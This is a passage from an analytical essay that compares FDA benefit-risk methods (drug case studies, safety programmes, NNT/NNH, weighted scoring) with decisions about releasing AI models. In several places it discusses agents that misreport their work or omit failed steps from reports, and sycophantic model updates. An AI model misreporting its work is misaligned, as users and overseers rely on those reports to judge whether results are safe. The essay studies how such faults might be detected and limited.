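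An AI company could use the same reasoning if it could identify the users who are able to check the model's work and limit the release to them. Experienced programmers with good automated tests might gain from a capable model that sometimes misreports its results, while beginners would not notice the errors. If the company releases the model to everyone, it has to count the harm to all users, including beginners.

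The FDA also considers harm to people other than the patient. For medicines and vaccines for infectious diseases, it considers the risk that patients will pass on the infection. Opioid painkillers are the most prominent case. Because other people may take the pills, the FDA weighs the risks of misuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose "for both patients and others". An opioid that clearly helped patients in severe pain could still fail the FDA's assessment if too many of the pills reached other people.

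A less honest AI model can also harm outsiders. In the database transfer example, the missing records belong to people who may never have used the model. The company's customer might be satisfied with the work. User ratings would not include this harm, so the company would have to look for it separately.

### What the FDA does not weigh

Some requirements apply however the benefits and risks balance. The FDA rejects a drug that lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness, even if it is harmless and patients want it. For serious diseases with few treatments, the FDA may accept greater risks, more uncertainty and smaller trials, but the drug must still meet this standard. A study showing that patients would accept the risks cannot replace evidence that the drug works.

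Devices have a similar requirement. A device is not approvable if there is no evidence of clinical benefit for the proposed use and the sponsor cannot agree with the FDA on a modified use that has such evidence. This requirement comes at the start of the worksheet and is fairly easy to meet, since reviewers may count a benefit that is not statistically significant. But a device that does not meet it is not approvable, even if it is very safe.

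Labels must also be truthful. A misleading label is a ground for refusing an application, and after approval it makes the drug "misbranded" under U.S. law. A sponsor cannot excuse a false statement about liver damage by showing that the drug greatly improves survival.

The data behind the label must also be sound. A badly conducted device trial or a faulty analysis can make the results unreliable. Drug sponsors sometimes submit extra calculations to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. They should include enough documentation for the agency to judge the data's quality and verify the results. These calculations cannot make up for serious gaps in the testing, even when they are well documented.

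An AI company's public statements about its model correspond to the label on a drug or device. By the FDA's standard, a false statement in a system card would be unacceptable regardless of how capable the model was. The model's own statements to users are harder to classify. A tendency to mislead users could count as a side effect, which the company would weigh against the model's benefits. But when an agent reports on its own work, the user relies on that report to decide whether the result is safe to use. The report therefore also serves as a label, which is a reason to treat false reports as disqualifying.

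A sponsor controls every word on a label, but no AI company can guarantee every sentence its model will produce, so a ban on any false report would stop every release. A company could instead set a maximum rate of false reports and refuse to raise it for any gain in ability. Choosing that rate would still require weighing harms against benefits, but the company would do so before it knew how impressive the next model was.

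### Can anyone reproduce the judgment?

The table and the worksheet organize the evidence, but they contain no formula for the decision. The FDA writes that the assessment "inevitably involves a qualitative, subjective judgment". Critics consider this a serious weakness. *Advancing structured decision-making in drug regulation at the FDA and EMA* (Angelis and Phillips, 2020) argues that a purely verbal method cannot quantify trade-offs or combine them. People can keep only a handful of considerations in mind at once, so a reviewer faced with a dozen effects may focus on one or two. The paper recommends that in complex cases regulators give each effect a numerical weight and use a model to add up the results, as European regulators have tried.

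The FDA replied in its 2013 plan that choosing such weights involves judgments that are "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary". A single total could also hide those judgments from readers behind a precise number. Many decisions are also not a simple yes or no, because the agency can approve a drug with conditions. The FDA therefore prefers to quantify individual benefits and harms as far as possible and to explain in words how it weighed them. It has not ruled out numerical methods, and its reviewers used weights in 2019 for a difficult decision on the heart drug ticagrelor.

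A reviewer who writes that the benefits outweigh the risks has implicitly weighted both, and leaving the weights unstated does not make them less arbitrary. But expressing them as numbers helps only if people can examine and dispute the numbers. The more important practical question is how often competent reviewers reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

In *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents*, MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020) looked for recorded disagreements in the files of 174 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. They found at least one in 42 files (24%). Most concerned details such as safety warnings or studies after approval. In 12 files (7%), the reviewers or their superiors disagreed about whether to approve the drug. The FDA required further study or a special safety programme for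 11 of these 12 drugs when it approved them, so it may have used such conditions to settle the disputes.

These figures probably understate the disagreement, because the researchers could count only what FDA staff had written down and had no files for drugs the agency refused. Still, only 7% of the files recorded a dispute over approval, which suggests that most approvals were not close decisions within the agency.

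*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* reports that, from 2010 to 2021, the FDA's decision differed from its outside advisers' vote in 25 of 207 votes on initial approvals, or 12%. In 20 of these cases the FDA approved the drug despite a negative vote, and in the other five it never approved a drug that the advisers had supported. The agency tends to consult advisers on difficult applications, so 12% may overestimate the rate of disagreement for drugs in general.

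The consulting firm Eastern Research Group also checked the table directly, in a study that covered 43 applications and included interviews with 104 FDA staff, according to the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2018). An FDA expert who had not seen the reviewers' tables filled in new ones from their detailed reviews. The new tables matched the originals well, although the originals varied in length and in the kind of content they presented. This is good evidence that the tables summarize the reviews faithfully, but much weaker evidence that the judgments are reproducible, because the expert worked from reviews in which the original reviewers had already interpreted the data. A proper test of reproducibility would give the raw application to two independent teams and compare their decisions, which none of these studies did.

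Deadlines may also affect the FDA's judgment. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, cites a study by Carpenter and colleagues of the period after 1992, when Congress tied the FDA's funding from drug companies to review deadlines. Approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and those approvals were associated with more safety problems later. The link does not prove that haste caused the problems, but it gives an AI company reason to be wary of judging a model's faults in the week before an announced launch.

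An AI company that adopted the FDA's table would be making subjective judgments too. It could reduce the problem by publishing the disagreements along with the decision. MacGregor and colleagues could count disputes only because the FDA had released separate reviews by its physicians, statisticians and managers. They worried that the agency's move to a single integrated review might end this. The public learned that expert testers had had doubts about the GPT-4o update only after OpenAI had withdrawn it.

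## Approving products with known serious harms, and on what conditions

The FDA's judgment is easiest to examine where the agency knew that a drug could kill some patients. Natalizumab, for multiple sclerosis, and alosetron, for irritable bowel syndrome, both left the market because of serious harms and returned with restrictions. Clozapine, for schizophrenia, has been sold in the United States since around 1990 despite a potentially fatal effect on the blood. Lorcaserin, a weight-loss drug, left the market in 2020 and did not return.

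### Natalizumab and a rare brain infection

In multiple sclerosis, immune cells damage nerves in the brain and spinal cord. Patients have relapses, and many become more disabled over time. Natalizumab makes it harder for immune cells to pass from the blood into inflamed tissue. In *A randomized, placebo-controlled trial of natalizumab for relapsing multiple sclerosis*, Polman, O'Connor and colleagues (2006) gave 627 patients the drug and 315 a placebo every four weeks for more than two years. The relapse rate after one year was 68% lower with the drug. Over two years, 17% of the patients on natalizumab had a lasting increase in disability, compared with 29% on the placebo.

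When the FDA approved natalizumab in November 2004, about 1,100 patients with multiple sclerosis had taken it for a year or more. None had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain infection that usually leads to death or severe disability. Jones and Katz recount in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients* that the company reported the first cases within weeks of approval. There were soon three cases, two of them fatal. In February 2005 the FDA announced the suspension of sales and halted all trials.

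The absence of earlier cases had been weak evidence of safety. If a drug causes an infection in one patient in 1,000, a group of 1,100 patients will have no cases about a third of the time.

Researchers then examined 3,116 people who had taken natalizumab in trials to find any infections they had missed, using brain scans and, for some, spinal fluid tests. According to NIH's *Evaluation of Patients Treated With Natalizumab Finds No New Cases* (2006), they confirmed only the three known cases, a risk of about 1 in 1,000 after an average of 18 months' treatment. Nobody knew the risk of longer treatment.

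For every 1,000 patients treated for two years, the main trial's results implied that about 120 fewer would have a lasting increase in disability, in exchange for roughly one case of PML, a brain infection. These outcomes are easier to compare than biopsies and missed cancers because both involve disability. They still differ in severity, since the trial measured an increase of one point on a disability scale and PML often kills.

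In March 2006 the FDA's advisers voted unanimously to bring natalizumab back, and it returned that year. The new label recommended it mainly for patients who had not benefited from other treatments or could not tolerate them, and specified that it be used alone. Both infected patients with multiple sclerosis had been taking it with interferon. In a separate trial of that combination, natalizumab had reduced the share of patients with worsening disability by only six percentage points.

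The drug also came with a programme called TOUCH, in which every patient, prescriber and infusion centre must enrol. Staff complete a checklist before each infusion. If any answer is yes, they withhold the infusion unless the prescriber specifically allows it. If the centre does not return the checklist, the company generally sends no more of the drug for that patient.

Infections continued, and FDA (2012) counted 201 cases among about 96,600 patients worldwide, or 2 in 1,000. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports 566 confirmed cases by June 2015, when the estimated risk had reached 4 in 1,000. These figures don't measure the effect of TOUCH, which covers only the United States, and part of the rise came from patients staying on the drug for longer. But nobody had a reliable way to prevent the infection, so a programme of checklists could at best detect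 it sooner. Jones and Katz, of the FDA's neurology division, asked "Does it really help?" at the end of their presentation on the programme.

TOUCH helped the FDA learn who was at risk. Because every American patient was enrolled, the agency could count both PML cases and people treated. The risk was higher after two years of treatment and in patients who had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system. Past infection with the JC virus, which causes PML but which most people carry harmlessly, was also a risk factor. In January 2012 the FDA cleared a blood test for antibodies to the virus.

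The test separates patients with very different risks. In FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the estimated risk is 1 in 10,000 for patients without antibodies, and 7 in 1,000 for those who have antibodies, have taken immunosuppressants and are in their fifth or sixth year of treatment. The test misses about 3% of people with antibodies, and 3% to 8% of patients who test negative become positive each year, so doctors have to repeat it. *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* puts the cumulative risk over six years at 1.7% for patients with antibodies, and 2.7% if they have also taken immunosuppressants. The figure of 1 in 1,000 that the advisers had in 2006 was far too low for these patients.

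### Alosetron and a narrower group of patients

Alosetron relieves irritable bowel syndrome with diarrhoea. In one 12-week trial of 647 women, 41% of those on the drug had adequate relief, compared with 29% on a placebo, according to *Pharmacological Therapies and Their Clinical Targets in Irritable Bowel Syndrome With Diarrhea*. The drug can also cause ischaemic colitis, in which a lack of blood damages part of the bowel, and constipation severe enough to obstruct or rupture the bowel. According to the label as reproduced in NDCList's *Lotronex Tablet*, about 2 in 1,000 women in the trials had ischaemic colitis within three months, some of them without warning signs.

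The FDA approved Lotronex in February 2000, and by November the agency had received 70 reports of serious harm. Woodcock (2000) explained to patients in *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* that the agency had offered the manufacturer a restricted programme as an alternative to withdrawal. The company chose to withdraw the drug.

Many patients wrote to the FDA to ask for the drug back. The consumer group Public Citizen opposed its return to general use, pointing out that four trial participants had had ischaemic colitis before the drug was approved and that drug companies funded some of the patient groups. The FDA acknowledged that the trials had shown both ischaemic colitis and constipation, but their worst consequences had appeared only after many more people took the drug.

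In June 2002, FDA allowed alosetron back on the market for women with severe diarrhoea-predominant irritable bowel syndrome who had not been helped by conventional treatment. According to FDA (2002), less than 5% of irritable bowel syndrome cases are severe, and only a fraction of those are diarrhoea-predominant. By the time alosetron returned, the agency had reports of 84 cases of ischaemic colitis and 113 of serious constipation, with four deaths in all.

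The narrower indication limited the number of women exposed and reserved the drug for those with most to gain, but it did not make the drug safer for any individual woman. In the trials, about 120 more women in every 1,000 had relief, and two in every 1,000 had ischaemic colitis. That trade-off is poor for someone with occasional cramps but may be reasonable for someone who cannot leave home for fear of incontinence.

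To prescribe alosetron, doctors had to enrol in a programme and be trained. Patients signed a form acknowledging the risks, and from 2010 pharmacists could dispense the drug only if the prescription carried a special sticker. In 2016 the FDA made the training voluntary and dropped the sticker, and in 2023 it ended the programme. FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information* gives the reasons. Reports of harm had been stable since 2002, and surveys suggested that prescribers understood the risks even though fewer were taking the training. Stable reports are weak evidence by themselves, because the number of patients was falling, so the rate of harm could have risen. Better evidence comes from a large database of health records, in which new users from 2016 to 2020 had ischaemic colitis at about the rate given on the label. The sticker and the compulsory training had probably been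 preventing little harm by the time they ended.

### Clozapine and regular blood tests

Clozapine can help people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed. Kane, Honigfeld and colleagues tested it on 268 such patients in *Clozapine for the Treatment-Resistant Schizophrenic* (1988). After six weeks, 30% of those on clozapine had responded, compared with 4% of those on an older drug, chlorpromazine.

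The main danger of clozapine is agranulocytosis, a collapse in the number of white blood cells that leaves patients unable to fight infections. In Finland in the 1970s, about half of the patients who developed severe blood disorders on the drug died. When the FDA approved clozapine, it therefore required regular blood tests, and pharmacies could not supply the next doses without a result. Doctors stopped the treatment if the count fell too far. *Clozapine-Induced Agranulocytosis* (Alvir et al., 1993) reports that, of 11,555 American patients followed under this system, 73 developed agranulocytosis and two of them died.

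The tests work because the count usually falls before the patient becomes ill and recovers once treatment stops. Natalizumab has no equivalent, although doctors can sometimes see PML on a scan before symptoms appear. These patients tend to do better, but it is unclear whether early detection is the reason.

Under the clozapine programme, missing paperwork could interrupt treatment for a patient whose blood was normal, and doctors avoided the drug partly because of the burden. In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme was unnecessary for safe use. The agency stopped enforcing it in February 2025 and formally removed it that June. The FDA still recommends the blood tests, but pharmacists no longer need to see the results. A rise in deaths in the coming years would suggest that the compulsory check protected patients better than the recommendation does.

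### Lorcaserin and a small excess of cancers

The weight-loss drug lorcaserin had modest benefits. *Multicenter, Placebo-Controlled Trial of Lorcaserin for Weight Management* (Smith et al., 2010) reported that patients lost an average of 5.8 kg in a year on the drug and 2.2 kg on a placebo. The FDA rejected lorcaserin in 2010, partly because of tumours in rats, but approved it in 2012 and required the sponsor to study its effects on the heart.

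That study followed 12,000 patients for a median of 3.3 years and found no increase in heart attacks or strokes. But 7.7% of the patients on lorcaserin were diagnosed with cancer, compared with 7.1% on placebo. The FDA calculated one additional cancer for every 470 patients treated for a year, and in February 2020 it asked the company to withdraw the drug.

A difference in cancer rates this small could easily be due to chance. But lorcaserin's benefit was too small to justify even a possible risk of cancer, so the FDA did not need to prove that the drug causes it. The agency also could not identify which patients were at risk or recommend a test that would catch the cancer in time.

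### What decided the four cases

| | Natalizumab | Alosetron | Clozapine | Lorcaserin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Disabling and often progressive | Disabling in severe cases | Severe mental illness | Excess weight |
| Alternatives | Had failed many of the intended patients | Had failed the intended patients | Had failed the intended patients | Diet, exercise and other drugs |
| Can doctors tell who is at risk? | Largely, since 2012 | No | Not in advance | No |
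| Can they catch the harm early? | Sometimes, but they cannot cure it | Often, from symptoms | Usually, from blood tests | No |
| FDA's decision | Restricted return | Restricted return, later relaxed | Approved with compulsory tests, later relaxed | Requested withdrawal |

The frequency of the harm explains little about these decisions. Serious harm affected a few in every 1,000 patients taking natalizumab, alosetron or lorcaserin, and nearly 1 in 100 taking clozapine, which perhaps had the strongest case for approval. The clearest difference is that the first three drugs in the table could help people whom other treatments had failed. Early detection made clozapine much safer, but natalizumab, which had a large benefit, was allowed without it.

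These four cases fit circumstances in which the FDA may accept a serious risk under its drug guidance, such as a clear advantage over existing treatments, a group of patients who benefit more, and workable ways to reduce the harm. The guidance also lists a circumstance that none of the cases illustrates, a lower dose that is safer but still gives a meaningful benefit.

### The FDA's instruments, from warnings to withdrawal

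The mildest condition is a warning in the label. A boxed warning, printed in a black frame at the top, is for the most serious risks. Neither kind of warning prevents a doctor from prescribing the drug. A narrower indication goes further by limiting the uses the FDA has approved, although American doctors may still legally prescribe the drug for other uses.

A Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) is a safety programme that the FDA can require for a drug with serious risks. Some consist of little more than a leaflet for patients. Stricter ones can be binding in practice because they make the supply of the drug depend on training, enrolment or test results, as the TOUCH programme for natalizumab does. The FDA can also require studies after approval, which don't restrict anyone, but their findings may justify stricter measures later. Withdrawal is the last resort, and the agency describes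 it as rare.

Warnings have a mixed record. Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal heart rhythms in patients with certain illnesses or on certain other medicines. In 1998 the FDA strengthened the boxed warning and the manufacturer wrote to doctors. *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride* (Smalley et al., 2000) compared prescriptions at three sites before and after these warnings. The share of users who should not have been taking the drug fell by only about two percentage points at each site, from 26%, 30% and 60% to 24%, 28% and 58%.

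A warning can also have too broad an effect. After the FDA warned in 2003 and 2004 that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in young people, prescriptions for adolescents fell by about 31% relative to the earlier trend, according to Lu and colleagues in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (2014). They also found more poisonings with psychiatric drugs and suspected that some depressed adolescents had gone untreated. Critics replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, so the fall in prescriptions is better established than the harm it may have caused.

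There is little evidence that REMS work. In 2013 the inspector general of the U.S. health department reviewed 49 of these programmes and reported that the FDA considered only seven to have met all their goals. The agency had no reliable way to measure whether they worked. A programme usually covers every patient from the start, which leaves no comparison group. Clozapine's blood tests are the most likely to have saved lives, because they detect a specific change in time for doctors to act on it.

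Required studies have a clearer record in these cases. The lorcaserin trial was designed to detect heart attacks, but it revealed cancers, which shows the value of following a large randomized group for years. However, the drug was approved in 2012 and the trial did not lead to a decision until 2020, and patients were taking the drug in the meantime.

### Conditions on a model update

An AI company could attach similar conditions to a model with a known fault. For example, an updated agent might complete more programming jobs than the current one but leave failed steps out of its reports more often. GPT-6.2 Astra left out failed steps more often than GPT-6 Astra, the model it replaced.

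The easiest condition is a notice. ChatGPT already displays a reminder that it can make mistakes, and OpenAI describes specific faults in its system cards. The reminder is too general to change what anyone does, and few users will read a system card. Cisapride's warning failed with trained professionals who had a duty to read it, so a company should not expect a warning to work better with ordinary users. A useful notice would appear when the agent finishes a job and name a specific check, such as "Compare the number of records in the old and new databases."

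Even then, users may ignore it. TOUCH had a stronger arrangement, since a centre that did not return the checklist risked losing its supply. The equivalent for an agent would be software that doesn't mark a job complete until a separate program has counted the records or run the tests. This wouldn't depend on users paying attention or the agent reporting its work accurately. It would work only for jobs whose results a program can check, which excludes much legal, medical and personal advice.

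A company can also restrict who uses the model. OpenAI reserved GPT-6 Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities for trusted testers, and Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to approved organizations. These restrictions were mainly meant to keep dangerous abilities from people who might misuse them. To protect users from false reports, a company would have to select customers by their ability to check the model's work. It can learn little about that ability from a subscription or a work email address, and nobody examines chat users as a doctor examines patients. If business customers build the model into their own products, the AI company may not know who the final users are.

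Restricting a model to certain tasks has a similar weakness. A company can recommend the model for programming and advise against using it for medical questions, but this is like a drug indication without a prescriber to apply it. People will ask about their symptoms anyway, so the company would need software that recognizes the excluded tasks and refuses them or passes them on.

In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive ChatGPT conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons for longer before it answers. Some subscribers complained that ChatGPT was switching models without telling them. Routing works as a safeguard only if the software recognizes these conversations and the second model handles them better.

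Sensitive conversations are hard to identify accurately when they are rare. Suppose that 1,500 of a million conversations are sensitive, and the software detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will catch 1,350 sensitive conversations and miss 150. It will also flag nearly 10,000 ordinary ones, so only about one in eight of the conversations it diverts will be sensitive. In medicine, so many false alarms could deny thousands of patients a useful drug, but here most of the people affected would get a slower answer or one in a different style, which is a minor harm if the second model is good. The 150 missed conversations are the bigger concern, especially if the company has released a more sycophantic model believing that routing makes it safe.

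Routing works better against sycophancy than against false reports. A user in distress often shows signs of it, but an agent may leave out a failed step in any long job, and the initial request looks the same whether or not it will.

For AI agents, the equivalent of a lower dose may be more practical. The company could limit how long the model works, or how many changes it makes, before a person or a program checks the result. An agent that moves 500 customer records at a time can still lose some, but the error is easier to find than in a transfer of two million. Users would lose some of the convenience they wanted from the new model.

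Monitoring after release is already common. OpenAI, for example, monitors all outside use in which GPT-6 Astra operates tools. An AI company has a great advantage over the FDA because it knows how often people use its model and can see, many times a day, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 jobs. But it still has to recognize the fault. Doctors were likely to diagnose PML because patients became gravely ill, but a missing customer record may cause no complaint for months.

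The company could audit a random sample of finished jobs, with customers' permission, by comparing each report with what the agent did, rather than wait for complaints. If one job in 1,000 has a serious omission, an audit of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one such job. Staff could do much of this before release, on past tasks, as OpenAI did when it compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor. The FDA treats an untested safety measure as a further source of uncertainty about a drug. By the same reasoning, a company that relies on routing or automatic checks to justify a release should first measure how many false reports or sycophantic answers still reach users despite them.

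If the conditions fail, the company can withdraw the model far faster than a drug maker can recall pills, as OpenAI showed with GPT-4o in April 2025. But users may object. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 to make way for GPT-5, so many people protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Like the letters about alosetron, the protests were evidence that people valued the product, but not evidence about its safety. Withdrawal also cannot undo harm already done. If a new version of an agent loses customers' records, the company still has to find the affected customers after it restores the previous version.

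## Putting benefits and harms on one scale

The FDA weighed natalizumab's effect on disability against a brain infection, and alosetron's relief of bowel symptoms against ischaemic colitis, without converting them to a common unit. Numerical methods try to make that conversion. The simplest only count the patients who benefit and the patients who are harmed. More complex methods multiply each effect by a weight for its importance, so the result depends on who chose the weights and how.

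### Numbers needed to treat and to harm

The number needed to treat (NNT) is how many patients doctors must treat for one more of them to benefit. The number needed to harm (NNH) is how many they must treat for one more to suffer a particular harm. Both compare the drug with a comparator, such as a placebo or an existing treatment, and both are one divided by the difference in absolute risk:

NNT = 1 / (share who benefit on the drug − share who benefit on the comparator)

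NNH = 1 / (share harmed on the drug − share harmed on the comparator)

In natalizumab's main trial, 29% of patients on placebo and 17% of those on the drug had a lasting increase in disability, so the number needed to treat (NNT) is 1 / (0.29 − 0.17), or about 8. One case of PML, a brain infection, per 1,000 patients gives a number needed to harm (NNH) of 1,000.

Alosetron's NNT for adequate relief is also about 8, and its NNH for ischaemic colitis is 500. The two drugs have about the same NNT, but one prevents lasting disability and the other relieves bowel symptoms, so NNT alone is not enough to compare drugs for different conditions.

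The calculation uses absolute differences because relative ones can mislead. A drug that halves a 20% risk has an NNT of 10, while one that halves a 0.2% risk has an NNT of 1,000. The FDA recommends that sponsors report both the absolute and the relative difference.

An NNT or NNH must also specify a time period. Lorcaserin's NNH for cancer was 470 over one year but about 170 (1 / 0.006) over the whole trial, which followed patients for a median of 3.3 years. Comparing the figure of 170 with a one-year NNT for weight loss would make the drug look worse than it was. If the excess of cancers was due to chance, the true difference is zero and there is no NNH.

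### Net benefit and weighted scores

Net benefit adds a weight for how bad the harm is:

net benefit = number of benefits − weight × number of harms

The weight is the number of benefits that one harm cancels out. Suppose a case of PML is as bad as 20 lasting increases in disability. Natalizumab prevents about 120 such increases per 1,000 patients treated for two years, so if it causes one case of PML among them, its net benefit is 120 − 20 × 1 = 100. At four cases per 1,000, the rate researchers estimated in 2015, the net benefit falls to 40, assuming the same effect on disability.

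People who disagree about the weight can still use the formula to find the break-even weight. With one infection per 1,000 patients, natalizumab does more good than harm unless a case of PML is worse than 120 lasting increases in disability. With four infections per 1,000, the break-even weight falls to 30. Two doctors who put the weight at 10 and 25, both below 30, would therefore reach the same decision. In the FDA's example of the breast cancer blood test, the break-even weight was 75 biopsies for each missed cancer.

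Multi-criteria decision analysis handles many effects at once. Analysts score each product on every effect, usually from 0 for the worst plausible result to 100 for the best. They multiply each score by the weight of that effect and add up the results:

total = weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …

Here is the calculation for two invented migraine drugs:

| | Weight | New drug's score | Existing drug's score |
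|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer migraine days | 60% | 90 | 50 |
| Little drowsiness | 20% | 40 | 80 |
| Little liver damage | 20% | 60 | 90 |
| **Weighted total** | | **74** | **64** |

The new drug scores ten points higher than the existing drug. If the weight on migraine days is lowered to 40% and the other two weights are raised to 30% each, the new drug's total falls to 66 and the existing drug's rises to 71. The ranking reverses although no patient's results have changed. The drugs tie when migraine days have a weight of about 47%. An analyst who reports only the original totals of 74 and 64 hides how close the decision is.

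A weight also has no meaning unless we know what range of outcomes the scores cover. A 20% weight for liver harm may be reasonable if a score of 0 means a mild, temporary change in blood tests, but it is far too low if 0 means liver failure. An analyst who scores overlapping effects separately, such as drowsiness and difficulty driving, will count much of the same harm twice.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses a simpler tool, the effects table, in its assessment reports. Each row shows the results for one important benefit or harm, with the drug and the comparator side by side and a note on the uncertainty. The table has no weights and no total, so readers have to weigh the effects themselves. The FDA suggests effects tables to sponsors as one way to present their results, as long as the tables include every important benefit and harm.

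### Where the weights come from

Experts can set the weights in a meeting, but they may care about different things from the people who will take the drug. Researchers can instead run formal studies that ask patients which harms they would accept for which benefits. The resulting evidence is called patient preference information.

In a swing-weighting exercise, researchers describe the worst and best result for each effect and ask participants which improvement matters most. That improvement gets 100 points, and participants rate the others against it. If a patient gives 100 points to having fewer migraines and 33 each to avoiding drowsiness and avoiding liver damage, dividing each score by the total of 166 gives the 60%, 20% and 20% in the table.

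In a discrete choice experiment, participants choose repeatedly between two hypothetical treatments that differ in several respects at once. Statisticians infer the weights from these choices instead of asking participants to state them. Suppose the choices imply that each percentage point of weight loss adds 1 unit to a treatment's appeal and each additional death per 10,000 patients subtracts 5. These participants would accept one additional death per 10,000 patients in exchange for five percentage points of weight loss.

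Holmes, Plumpton and colleagues (2018), in *Patient‐Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments*, applied weights from discrete choice experiments to trial results for epilepsy drugs, then compared the drugs' ranking by patients' preferences with the ranking from the clinical studies. It is less clear how much the weights depend on how patients are asked. Few studies had compared methods directly when Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, gave both exercises to 459 Dutch adults with diabetes. Half the participants started with one exercise and half with the other, so that the order would not bias the comparison.

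The FDA considers preference studies most useful when a treatment has significant or uncertain risks, when patients disagree about what matters, or when patients and health professionals are likely to disagree. It expects researchers to use a broad, representative sample and to write their analysis plan before collecting data.

### The survey behind a weight-loss implant

The FDA first considered evidence of this kind in an approval decision in January 2015, according to RTI's *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*. Researchers from the FDA and RTI, a research institute, had surveyed 540 American adults with obesity (a body mass index of 30 or more). In a discrete choice experiment, participants chose between hypothetical weight-loss devices that differed in effectiveness, safety and other respects.

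The researchers used the answers to build a tool that estimates the smallest weight loss for which a patient would accept a device's risks. It can also estimate the highest risk of death that a patient would tolerate for a given weight loss. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01% risk of death, or 1 in 10,000, in return for losing about 10% of their body weight and keeping it off for five years.

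The FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant that blocks signals in the vagus nerve, which connects the stomach and the brain. Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*, which reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence, describes a trial in which investigators assigned 162 patients to the active device and 77 to a sham. The investigators measured how much of their excess weight (the weight above a BMI of 25) patients lost.

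The trial missed both of its main effectiveness targets. The first was for patients with the active device to lose at least ten percentage points more of their excess weight after a year than those with the sham. They lost 24.4% and the sham group lost 15.9%, a difference of 8.5 points. The second was for 55% of the treated patients to lose at least a fifth of their excess weight and for 45% to lose at least a quarter. The results were 52.5% and 38.3%.

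The device met its safety target. The implant, the procedure to place it or the therapy caused serious adverse events in 3.7% of patients, well under the 15% limit. The rate was 8.6% when general complications of surgery were included. Nobody died. Milder problems were common, with heartburn or indigestion affecting 24% of patients with the active device, compared with 4% in the sham group.

According to Drug Discovery and Development, the FDA's advisers agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks for the intended patients and found that the 18-month results supported lasting weight loss. The difference between the groups had grown to 13.5 points by then, but only 72% of the treated patients and 55% of the sham group were still in the study. The FDA considered the trial, the advisers' view and the survey, which showed that some patients would accept the risks of such an implant for the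 expected weight loss.

The survey supports the approval less firmly than this suggests. The average patient in the trial had a BMI of 40.9, so excess weight made up about 39% of body weight. Patients with the active device lost roughly 9.5% of their body weight, close to the 10% in the survey's example. But the sham group lost about 6%, so the device itself accounted for little more than 3%, and the trial had lasted 18 months rather than five years. The trial was also far too small to show that the risk of death was as low as 1 in 10,000. The tool gives other thresholds for other risks, so these figures do not prove that the FDA misread the survey, but they do show that a preference study measures only which trade-offs patients would accept. A trial still has to establish the device's actual benefits and risks.

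The case is also hard to reconcile with the FDA's practice of judging a product for its patients as a group. A survey can find that cautious patients would refuse a device and risk-tolerant ones would want it. Approving the device gives the risk-tolerant patients a choice, provided doctors properly explain its benefits and risks to everyone.

Sponsors have been slow to follow this example. When *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* appeared, preference information had contributed to only five completed device decisions, partly because sponsors were unsure how to design an acceptable study. FDA (2026) announced new guidance in March. Its presentation on the guidance, *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information over the Total Product Life Cycle*, encourages sponsors to consult patients earlier, for instance to decide which outcomes a trial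 should measure.

### How strict should the statistical test be?

Weights can also help decide how much proof the FDA should demand. In a conventional trial, a drug has to pass a statistical test that an ineffective drug would pass by luck no more than 2.5% of the time. A stricter test lets through fewer ineffective drugs but rejects more effective ones. The FDA applies the same threshold to mild and fatal diseases.

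Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated a separate threshold for each of 25 diseases by minimizing the expected harm from both kinds of mistake. Leaving aside the harm during the trial itself, which they also included, the expected harm per patient is:

chance that the drug is ineffective × chance that it passes × harm from side effects + chance that the drug is effective × chance that it fails × severity of the disease

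They took the severities from a study of the burden of disease in the United States, on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71. They put the harm from side effects at 0.07 for every drug, so wrongly rejecting a drug for pancreatic cancer counted as about ten times as bad as wrongly approving one.

Suppose sponsors test 100 effective and 100 ineffective drugs for pancreatic cancer, with 1,027 patients in each group of each trial. At the usual significance threshold of 2.5%, two or three ineffective drugs pass and 19 effective ones fail. If each ineffective drug that passes counts as 0.07 units of harm and each effective drug that fails counts as 0.71, the total harm is about 14. At a threshold of 27.9%, 28 ineffective drugs pass but only one effective drug fails, and the total is about 3.

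| Disease | Severity | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

In the published version of their paper, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) give ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. They conclude that the FDA is much too strict with drugs for the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lenient with drugs for less deadly ones.

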